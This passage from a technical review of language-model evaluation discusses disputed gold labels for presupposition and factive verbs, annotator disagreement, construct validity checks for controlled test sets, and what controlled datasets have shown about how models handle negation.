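| Likely in general (has a smartphone) | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Moderately likely (has a brother) | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Unlikely (has a wetsuit) | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The right-hand column has the lower ratings, but it should have the higher ones if listeners strengthen the presupposition only when the if-clause is irrelevant. After a sentence such as "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit", readers were far from certain that Sara had a wetsuit. They may have factored in how common wetsuits are, or distrusted a speaker who says something so odd. Either way, the label "entailment" overstates what these readers concluded.

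Four models rated the same sentences after writing out their reasoning. The researchers compared the ratings with people's, and had a Claude Haiku model grade the reasoning against a checklist of 59 yes/no questions drawn from linguistic theory. One question was whether the model had identified the word that triggers the presupposition. With the line of background, the results were:

| Model | Rating, relevant | Rating, irrelevant | Correlation with people | Checklist score |
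|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 6.17 | not significant | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.87 | 0.26 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.00 | 5.73 | 0.38 | 39% |

The order of the models reverses depending on whether they are compared with people or scored on the checklist. Qwen ranked the sentences most like people did but had the worst checklist score, while GPT-5 had the best checklist score but no significant correlation with people's judgments. GPT-5 and Gemini also gave higher ratings when the if-clause was irrelevant, which the account of strengthening predicts but people did not do. The larger models may just be better at explaining themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that their checklist may not match how people reason. Two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with the grading model on 79% of the questions.

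### Context can move a verb out of its textbook class

The same question about labels arises with verbs. Textbooks class "know" as factive, which means that the clause after it should count as true even when the sentence is a question. They class "tell" and "believe" as non-factive. This division can be checked against two datasets of graded judgments, one collected without context and one with it.

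In *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, White, Rudinger and colleagues (2018) present MegaVeridicality, a dataset of 3,938 sentences with almost no specific content except the verb, such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened". Half of the sentences are negated. For each sentence, ten people answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no" when asked whether the thing happened, and a statistical model combined their answers into a single score.

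Even for these bare sentences, people's answers sometimes differ from the textbook's. In theory, a person who "didn't refuse to do a particular thing" may or may not have done it. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, converted people's answers to a scale from −3 (did not happen) to +3 (happened), and the average for this sentence was 2.1, close to a definite yes.

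The CommitmentBank, published in 2019, puts the context back. De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, in *The CommitmentBank*, collected 1,200 passages from newspapers, fiction and conversations. The last sentence of each contains one of 48 verbs in a question, under negation, after "if" or with a word such as "might". At least eight people per passage rated how certain the speaker was that the clause after the verb was true, from −3 (certain that it is false) to +3 (certain that it is true). The same verb could get very different ratings:

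| Verb | Textbook class | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | factive | "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds…?" | +3 |
| know | factive | "How do you know the baby was born here?" | −0.25 |
| tell | non-factive | "Did I ever tell you that's where Paul and I met?" | +3 |
| tell | non-factive | "…if he'd been told that Berowne was dead of a coronary" | −0.75 |

Factive verbs got higher ratings overall, but a verb's textbook class explained little of the variation in ratings across the 982 passages that the researchers analysed. On a 0-to-1 measure of explained variation, class scored 0.126, about the same as the grammatical person of the verb's subject ("I", "you" or someone else), at 0.124. The individual verb scored 0.228. Person matters because a speaker who doesn't "know that I would ever want a cat" is expressing doubt. All eight raters of that passage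 thought the speaker leaned towards not wanting a cat.

A test that labels every clause after "know" as true would therefore mark a model wrong for interpreting the question about the baby correctly. Simple third-person statements such as "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract" reduce this risk, but a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model interprets "know" in conversation.

### When readers really disagree

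An average rating can hide disagreement among raters. In about two thirds of the 982 passages, some raters took the speaker to be committed to the clause and others did not. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether such disagreement is just carelessness. They showed each of 500 NLI pairs from five datasets to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was. After removing unreliable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

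If each pair had one right answer and raters disagreed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. The researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, they found a substantial second cluster. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and whether what somebody "confesses" must be true.

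In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, so some of this increase may be noise. Still, a dataset maker can't assume that an extra sentence of background will produce agreement.

### Drop the item, keep the spread or ask for a strict reading

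One solution is to drop contested items. Jiang and de Marneffe kept a CommitmentBank passage only if at least 80% of its ratings were on the same side (positive, negative or zero), which left 556 of the 1,200 passages. Few people would defend a model's wrong answer on one of these. But the diagnosis then covers only clear cases, which may share a pattern. Of the remaining passages with negation, 58% were of the type "I don't think…", which nearly always signals that the speaker doubts the clause that follows, so a model can do well on them by learning that phrase. A milder solution is to keep doubtful items in the set but leave them unscored, as KaBLE, a test about knowledge and belief, does with some of its items (see "What have controlled sets shown about factivity and presupposition?").

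Researchers can also keep the whole spread of answers. Averaging does not do this. In another dataset that Jiang and de Marneffe used, one sentence received the ratings −3, 1.5 and 3. The mean is 0.5, close to neutral, which none of the three people had chosen. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers, for instance by cross-entropy:

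H = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose label k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of readers choose entailment and 40% choose neutral. A model that assigns 60% and 40% scores 0.67, and a model that assigns 95% and 5% scores 1.23. Scoring against the majority label would count both models as correct, but this method can detect overconfidence as well as wrong answers. It requires many ratings per item, and if a chat model gives only one answer, the researcher has to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities.

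The third option is to instruct readers to judge strictly. FactBank, a dataset about whether events in the news really happened, was labelled by trained annotators who were told to ignore world knowledge and the surrounding text. If an article reported that somebody said an event happened, they labelled the event neutral, because people can say false things. Crowd workers without these instructions often judged such events to be real. When Jiang and de Marneffe tested BERT on FactBank, 44% of its errors were reported events that it classified as real. Many of these answers would be correct by the crowd workers' standard.

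Strict labels are fair only if the model has a way to learn that the standard is strict. A classifier can learn this from labelled training examples, but a chat model can learn it only from the prompt. The label for an interrupted event, as when someone was building a house but the money ran out, depends on a similar choice (see "What have controlled sets shown about tense and aspect?").

### An extreme case

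Agreement can be so low that a single gold label means very little. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, wrote 300 short scenarios in which somebody speaks indirectly, for example through sarcasm or by changing the subject. Three students read each scenario and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

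Kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.25 for sarcasm, 0.06 for changing the subject and 0.21 overall. All three student annotators chose the same emotion for 43 scenarios, and only two of them agreed on 163. On the other 94, each student chose a different emotion, and another annotator picked the gold label. In one of these, a person whose sibling is going out again says "Oh, it's fine" and offers to make dinner. The students chose sadness, surprise and joy.

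Of seven models, Llama 3.1 70B without written reasoning and Qwen2.5 7B with it matched the gold label most often, at 25% of the time. Across all seven, reasoning made almost no difference (20.2% with it and 20.0% without). Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than 25% in any setting, although the scoring counted unreadable replies as wrong, including 37% of Gemini's replies without reasoning.

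Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with a human figure of 54%, but the 54% is the share of scenarios on which exactly two of the three students agreed, not a score anyone achieved. Individual students matched the gold label 61% of the time, but their own votes had helped decide it. The counts above allow a fairer comparison, since they show that any two students chose the same emotion only 32% of the time. The models may still be worse than people at this task, but the gap is probably much smaller than 29 points.

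A wrong answer on one of the 94 split scenarios is hardly evidence of a reasoning failure, since two of the three students' answers would also count as wrong. The sarcasm scenarios are a better place to look for one, because the students agreed most on them and the models did worst, averaging 15%. Asking only whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral would also help, since the students agreed on that in 38 of the split scenarios.

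### Has a model failed if it reads as people do?

NLI researchers argued about what counts as a right answer long before chat models existed. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise definition of the task in 2005, one that would limit how much world knowledge could count and separate what a sentence entails from what it suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that language technology should model the inferences people draw in practice. Most large datasets since then have followed Manning.

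On Manning's view, a model that answers "unknown" instead of concluding that Theo has a wife has misunderstood the speaker. The theory partly supports this view, because its defenders expect listeners to strengthen the presupposition, and a label based only on the first step leaves out that strengthening. Azin and colleagues say that they contrast the two labels in the Theo study to probe models, and they do not claim that the theories are inadequate.

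The case for strict labels is strongest when a reader needs to know exactly what a text commits its author to. A lawyer who asks whether a witness said that Theo was married needs to know that the witness only took it for granted. People also make clear mistakes. Crowd workers did much worse on HANS than people with a background in linguistics, and nobody would relabel "The doctor was paid by the actor" to match the crowd workers' answers. Those workers would presumably accept the correction if someone pointed out the passive, but a listener who concludes that Theo has a wife would see nothing to correct.

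Much of the dispute disappears if the question states its standard. The prompts for both CONFER and the Theo study asked what must be true, and the researchers then scored the answers against labels for what people conclude. A clearer test would ask two separate questions and add a control sentence:

| Sentence | Does the sentence alone guarantee that Theo has a wife? | Would a listener normally conclude that Theo has a wife? |
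|---|---|---|
| If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife. | Disputed ("no" on satisfaction theories) | Yes |
| If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets. | No | No |

A model that answers "yes" to either question about the second sentence is wrong on both views. If it answers "no" to both and says that a listener would conclude from the first sentence that Theo has a wife, it reads these sentences as people do. Its answer to the disputed question then shows which standard it applies when asked what a sentence guarantees, and researchers can report that answer without scoring it.

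## How is a controlled set checked before its results are believed?

Even when its labels are right, a controlled set may not measure what its makers say it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly.

Suppose a researcher has written a small set about negation, with 50 situations and four items for each. These are the items about a museum:

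| Sentence | Is the museum open today? | Is the museum closed today? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is open today. | Yes | No |
| The museum is not open today. | No | Yes |

A model that ignores "not" gets the first row right and the second row wrong.

### The parts of construct validity

Content validity is how well the items cover the phenomenon. The museum set covers only "not" after a form of "be", so it leaves out "never", "nobody", prefixes such as "un-", and sentences in which "not" applies to a single phrase. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls this construct underrepresentation. The researcher can either add the missing kinds of negation or describe the set more narrowly, as a test of "not" in simple sentences.

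A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. Models that do well on the museum set should also do well on the negation items in GLUE's diagnostic set. A test has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If the museum set ranks models in the same order as a geography quiz, it may only measure general capability.

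Ecological validity is the relevance of the test to real settings. A doctor's note may report "no sign of a fracture" in the middle of a long paragraph, and a model that passes the controlled test may still misread the note. Researchers could check for this by testing the same models on real notes.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. If the museum set and GLUE's negation items rank models differently, one of the tests may be faulty, or negation may involve several separate skills. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Freiesleben advises researchers to doubt the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

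Borsboom sets a higher standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability really exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too hard to show for reasoning in language models, since research on the models' internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. But negation is also fairly narrow, and Nguyen and colleagues could add "not" to a translation by altering a model's internal activity, which is the kind of causal evidence needed to meet Borsboom's standard.

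### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers deal with validity. Of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, 2,189 mentioned "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected and annotated 445.

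To measure agreement, the team had 46 of the articles reviewed twice. The average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.524. For a yes/no question, that would mean two reviewers gave the same answer 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore less exact than their decimals suggest:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Defines it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
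| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of a composite phenomenon separately, as a controlled set does. The figures do not measure how often makers of controlled sets check their own work, because the search could miss articles that used a term such as "challenge set" instead of "benchmark".

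Bean and colleagues also advise researchers to measure only the phenomenon. Most tasks require other abilities, such as following instructions, and 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can be difficult to produce. They recommend testing such abilities separately, letting models retry when they get the format wrong, and checking any program that extracts answers from longer replies.

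Much of the checking in the museum set relies on the affirmative sentences. They have the same questions, format and vocabulary as the negative ones, so a model that gets only 70% of the affirmative ones right has some problem besides negation. Only the drop in accuracy from affirmative to negative sentences is evidence about how the model handles "not".

### Checking the items

The researcher can begin with a partial-input baseline, giving a model only the sentence or only the question. Accuracy should be close to 50%. A higher score means that one part of the item gives away the answer on its own, as many SNLI hypotheses do.

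This check misses shortcuts that use both halves. In the museum set, a model could count the words "not" and "closed" and answer "yes" if the total is even. This rule gets all four items right but fails on "The museum is not only open today but also free", so the set needs some sentences like that one.

A partial-input baseline can also go out of date. The questions in MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset, were intended to be unanswerable without the documents they are about. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B has since scored over 26 out of 100 without the documents.

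Next, people who have not seen the questions rate how natural each sentence sounds. For example, "The patient is not alive" sounds odder than "The patient is alive" because most people would say "dead". If the negative sentences get lower ratings, their oddness could explain why a model scores lower on them. Ratings can miss ambiguity, however. "All the museums are not open" may sound natural, but it can mean either that none is open or that only some are.

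A human baseline shows whether people can do the task. Participants need the same instructions, answer options and worked examples as the models, since any difference in these could explain a gap in scores. If most people get an item wrong, its wording or gold label probably needs correcting. But a high human score doesn't prove that negation causes the models' errors, because a layout or rare word that people barely notice might cause a model to answer wrongly.

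Changing "Answer yes or no" to "Answer no or yes" reveals whether a model favours an option because of its position. The researcher should count how many answers change, because average accuracy can hide this bias. On a balanced set, a model that always picks the first option scores 50% in either order, even though every answer changes. The pattern of scores across the four items reveals a preference for the word "yes", which swapping the order does not detect.

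Rewording the questions shows whether a result depends on one phrasing, as it did in the benchmark on "probably" and "might" when "not correct" replaced "incorrect". It cannot reveal a fault that every version shares, such as a wrong gold label. A careless rewording can also change the right answer. For example, "Can people visit the museum today?" is a poor substitute for "Is the museum open today?", because the museum may be open but full.

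Researchers can use unseen words to test whether a model relies on what it remembers about particular words. For example, they might replace the museum with the invented "Tarvel Gallery". If accuracy falls, the model may have been using remembered facts or phrases, or the strange name may have made the sentence harder. Scores on the affirmative sentences help distinguish these explanations, since a harder name should lower those scores too.

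Finally, the test items may have leaked into the models' training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items unpublished and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes the test easy to find in training data. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, where models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had seen some of the originals. Before blaming leakage for a similar drop on another test, a researcher should have people try both sets, in case the new items are harder. New items built from an old template can't show whether a model has learned the template itself.

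### Did the model lack the knowledge or the reasoning?

A model that wrongly predicts a drug will help a patient may lack knowledge of the drug's dangers, or it may have that knowledge but fail to apply it. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tried to separate these explanations by pairing each reasoning item with two statements that test the relevant knowledge.

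The dataset has ten items for each of four kinds of clinical inference. In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The model must decide whether this entails, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The gold label is contradiction. In one knowledge probe, the model judges whether it is true that she should not take this dose, because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially fatal side effect. In the other, it judges whether it is true that the dose is acceptable and does not increase that risk.

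The six models were o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B. Each answered every item ten times, with prompts for either a direct answer or a chain of thought. (Models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 reason before answering in any case.) The published scores give these averages across the six models:

| What the model must work out | Main items, direct | Main items, chain of thought | Knowledge probes |
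|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence shows that a treatment works | 40% | 52% | 93% |
| Whether drug, dose and patient fit together | 4% | 5% | 96% |
| Whether the findings support a diagnosis | 25% | 24% | 93% |
| How serious a risk is | 9% | 10% | 86% |

Jullien and colleagues report that the models average 25% on the main items and 92% on the probes, although the individual scores for the main items average 21%. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it.

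The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Guessing gives 50% on the probes but 33% on the main items, which have three labels. The metformin probes also mention the risk of lactic acidosis, whereas in the main item the model has to produce it unprompted.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one item, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, with no comparison group, and the claim is that the cream speeds up healing. The evidence neither establishes nor contradicts the claim, so the label should be "neutral" by the study's own definition, and the paper describes a "neutral" answer as correct. Yet the template for these items gives "contradiction" as the gold label. If the scoring followed the template, a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong.

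When a model answered the same item repeatedly, 87% of its answers agreed on average. Jullien and colleagues attribute this consistency to systematic shortcuts, but a model that systematically disagreed with faulty labels would be just as consistent. Having doctors answer the items as a human baseline could help decide between these explanations. The researchers could also add the fact from the true probe to the main item. If a model then answered correctly, its problem had been recalling the fact rather than reasoning with it.

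Another approach makes a model's knowledge useless. Gu and colleagues took 161,000 connected facts from the public database Wikidata and gave new names to the people, places and other entities. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, and the explorer George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. A language model then wrote thousands of documents about this invented world, and the researchers restored the real names to create a matching set about the real world.

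They also wrote 1,200 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the second replaces Reynolds with the invented Derek Veylan. The table shows F1 scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words in a model's answer match the correct answer. GPT-5-mini used medium reasoning effort, and prompts that included documents instructed both models to write out their reasoning.

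| Information given | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 38.3 |
| All the necessary documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 80.3 |

The first row is a partial-input baseline. It confirms that models could answer some of the questions about the real world from memory, but that memory did not help with the invented one. In the last row, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the invented names did not make the reasoning harder.

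The large gaps in the middle rows arose partly because the search tool worked less well in the invented world. A single search found 45% of the necessary documents there, compared with 56% in the real world. Without the last row, someone could easily have mistaken the search tool's weaker performance for a failure of reasoning. A controlled set avoids this problem by putting all the necessary information in each item.

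Models can still use what they know as a shortcut when the text is available. In another task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. With the full text of each page, GPT-5-mini succeeded 52.3% of the time in the real world and 30.6% in the invented one. Models can also still use general knowledge after renaming. If an engineer called Derek Veylan defuses a bomb, a model can infer that it did not explode.

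**True and false facts.** A model's knowledge can also be made to point to the wrong answer. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, collected 3,000 inferences that combine true or false statements with valid or invalid steps. Four OpenAI models saw worked examples and then judged, usually in one word, whether each step was valid. These are the results for the weakest and strongest:

| Statements | Step | Example | Items | GPT-3 (curie) | GPT-4 |
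|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armor is made of metal. Metal conducts electricity. So armor conducts electricity. | 1,178 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| All true | Invalid | Armor is made of metal. Metal conducts heat. So armor conducts electricity. | 541 | 10.4% | 42.1% |
| Some false | Valid | Armor is made of metal. Metal conducts water. So armor conducts water. | 609 | 96.2% | 75.2% |
| Some false | Invalid | Armor is made of wood. Wood conducts heat. So armor conducts electricity. | 672 | 17.4% | 90.0% |

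GPT-3 accepted nearly every step. GPT-4 scored 79.2% overall, but it rejected 90% of the invalid steps that included a false statement and only 42% of those in which every statement was true. In many cases it seems to have judged whether the statements were true instead of whether the reasoning was valid.

These models are long out of date. Differences in writing may also explain part of the pattern, because experts wrote 500 of the valid inferences from true statements, while GPT-3 and another model generated the rest of the dataset. Some labels are wrong too. For example, the paper lists "Humans have hearts" among GPT-4's factual errors, with "false" as the gold label.

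The museum set doesn't need this control, because no training data could show whether an unnamed museum is open today. To test whether a model can process "not" when a sentence conflicts with its training data, the researcher could add items such as "Paris is not in France" and ask what the sentence claims.

### Can statistics measure validity?

Researchers can test convergent and discriminant validity with scores from many models, because both are claims about correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138).

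They also devised a test for a single benchmark that may have the wrong label:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with benchmarks for the suspected concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks for the claimed concept

Here ρ is the correlation between two rankings of the models, and a positive result favours the suspected concept. BBQ is a benchmark about social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just be reasoning badly. For accuracy on BBQ, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

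Desai and colleagues suggest that the makers of a new benchmark run some of the same models on it and compare the results with the published scores. This would take fairly little work for the museum set, but Desai and colleagues' collection does not include negation among its concepts, so the researcher would also have to run those models on other negation sets.

General ability is another obstacle because stronger models tend to do better on everything. The museum set could therefore correlate with reasoning benchmarks even if it measured negation well. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for this. The researcher could partly correct for it by comparing how much each model's score drops from affirmative to negative sentences, instead of comparing total scores, though the size of that drop is unreliable in a small set.

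Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a more elaborate method based on factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities:

x = Lf + e

For each language model, x is a list of p scores and f is a list of k hidden abilities. L gives the strength of the link between each ability and each score, and e contains the errors specific to each test. Kearns's version lets a model's size influence its abilities. It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which the models answered without written reasoning.

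In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's version, the largest factor explained 41%. Rescaling the scores probably caused the drop, because an analysis that rescaled them in the same way but left out model size also gave 41%. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor had merely reflected model size. Kearns's version predicted scores on new tasks better on average than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

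This method cannot validate a set about one phenomenon from its total score, because it needs more scores than hidden abilities. The researcher would have to divide the set into parts, such as "not", "never", "nobody" and "un-". With p parts and one hidden ability, the analysis has 2p unknowns and p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances from which to estimate them:

| Parts | Unknowns | Variances and covariances | Result |
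|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Too little information |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Just enough to estimate, but not to test the fit |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | The data can contradict the model |

At least four parts are therefore needed to test whether the different kinds of negation reflect one ability. Testing discriminant validity would require similar parts for another phenomenon, such as tense. Ideally each phenomenon would be tested in several formats, since scores on yes/no tests may correlate only because the tests share a format.

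The analysis also needs scores from many models. Kearns notes that an earlier study with only 29 models got a poor fit, and most studies of a single phenomenon test fewer than that. The scores must also vary. If 49 out of 50 models score 100% on the museum set and one scores 50%, correlations reveal little about the set's validity, even though the low score may correctly identify the one model that ignores "not".

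## What have controlled sets shown about negation?

Handling a sentence with "not" in it takes several skills, and most negation datasets test only one or two of them:

| Skill | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Noticing the negation | Does the model complete "A robin is a…" and "A robin is not a…" differently? |
| Finding its scope (the words it applies to) | Which words does "not" apply to in "I do not call customer service often"? |
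| Drawing the right inference | Does "They watched me constantly for weeks" entail "They did not leave me on my own for weeks"? |
| Producing a suitable alternative | What is not the capital of Spain? |

Models from 2019 often failed at the first skill. More recent open models register a negation internally but still often give the answer it rules out.

### Noticing the negation

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT on 72 simple sentences from a 1983 study of human brain responses. For each sentence, BERT assigned probabilities to two endings, such as "bird" and "tree" after "A robin is a" or "A robin is not a". The true ending got the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. For example, BERT assigned "bird" a higher probability than "tree" even after "A robin is not a".

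BERT handled "not" better in sentences that people might naturally say. Ettinger added 16 items from a later brain study, some of them natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger of two BERT models preferred the true ending for all of the natural negated sentences but none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in training text. BERT was trained to predict words, and people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Even the brain response measured in the 1983 study, which occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word, did not adjust to "not" in these simple sentences.

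Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a larger test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, adding negation to 42,867 factual statements with a missing word. BERT completed both "Birds can…" and "Birds cannot…" with "fly". The larger BERT gave the same top answer with and without negation in 0.3% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fact. The models could not decline to answer, which would often be the sensible response to a prompt such as "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of…". In a separate experiment, they trained BERT to label sentences about invented facts as true or false, and it then labelled new sentences with and without "not" perfectly. BERT could therefore learn negation from labelled examples, even if predicting missing words had not taught it.

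García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to generate 381,300 true and false sentences, about two thirds of them with a negation. They asked models of up to 65 billion parameters whether each sentence was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", so the models did not write out any reasoning. The table gives a typical sentence for each condition and the accuracy of three models:

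| Typical sentence | Right answer | LLaMA 65B | Vicuna 13B | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

LLaMA answered "True" to almost every sentence. Flan-T5 judged the affirmative sentences well but labeled nearly every negated sentence false, so it seems to have relied on negation as a cue for "False" rather than on the sentence's meaning. Two native speakers checked 220 sentences and agreed with about 90% of the labels, but they found fewer than half of the sentences plausible as something a person would say.

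Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured separately whether models respond to a negation and whether they answer correctly. They tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a…" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". For each pair, they compared the scores a model gave to two possible next words, such as "frog" and "mammal". The models preferred the correct word for 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation did shift the scores towards the correct word for the negated prompt, but often not by enough to change the answer.

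Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, the part of a network that moves information between words, in the middle and later layers. Attention there promotes words that often occur with the negated term, such as "frog" with "amphibian". When they switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. Accuracy also remained far below the scores on affirmative prompts, so this shortcut explains only part of the failure.

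### Finding the scope

Few datasets test scope directly. NaN-NLI does so through inference, with sentences in which "not" applies to only one phrase. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, had two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, mark the scope in 1,078 sentences from real reviews. Each prompt contained ten solved examples but no instructions and no written reasoning. The models had to give the scope in one of four formats:

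| Format | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each part of the sentence 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Naming the last word of the scope takes no more understanding of negation than copying out the whole scope, so Qwen's drop from 76.0% to 32.6% is weak evidence about its grasp of scope. The model more likely failed to work out the task from the examples. The same problem may explain the scores on an easier task, copying out the negation itself. The only negations were "not", "no" and "n't", yet GPT-J scored 62.0% and Qwen 64.3%, both below the baseline of 64.7%. A version with instructions would show how much of the difficulty comes from negation.

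Yanaka and Yamamoto also tried replacing the ten examples with a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity as it processed them. They tested only sentences that the model had answered correctly with the examples. For copying out the negation, the vector alone restored about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen's. For scope, it restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and format. The models seem to form a less compact internal summary of the scope task, perhaps because its answers are several words long.

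### Drawing the right inference

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested inferences from longer texts. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages with negative expressions, such as "no", "without" and "in the absence of", and wrote questions about what the negated statements implied. They also wrote three new versions of each passage, one that reworded the negation, one that changed its scope and one that removed it. For example, one passage said that a place had banned selling alcohol and even transporting it outside the home. In the version with the changed scope, selling alcohol was illegal but transporting it was still legal.

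The dataset has 14,182 questions and more than 200 different negative expressions. The last column of the table shows how often models and people answered a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions:

| | Accuracy | All four versions right |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 3B, trained on the dataset | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| InstructGPT, direct answers | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| InstructGPT, chain of thought | 66.3% | 27.3% |
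| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

The trained model tended to keep its answer when the passage changed. On questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right 91% of the time when changing the negation's scope left the correct answer the same, but only 63% of the time when the correct answer changed. In another 1,080 cases, removing the negation reversed the correct answer, and the model changed its answer in only 44% of them.

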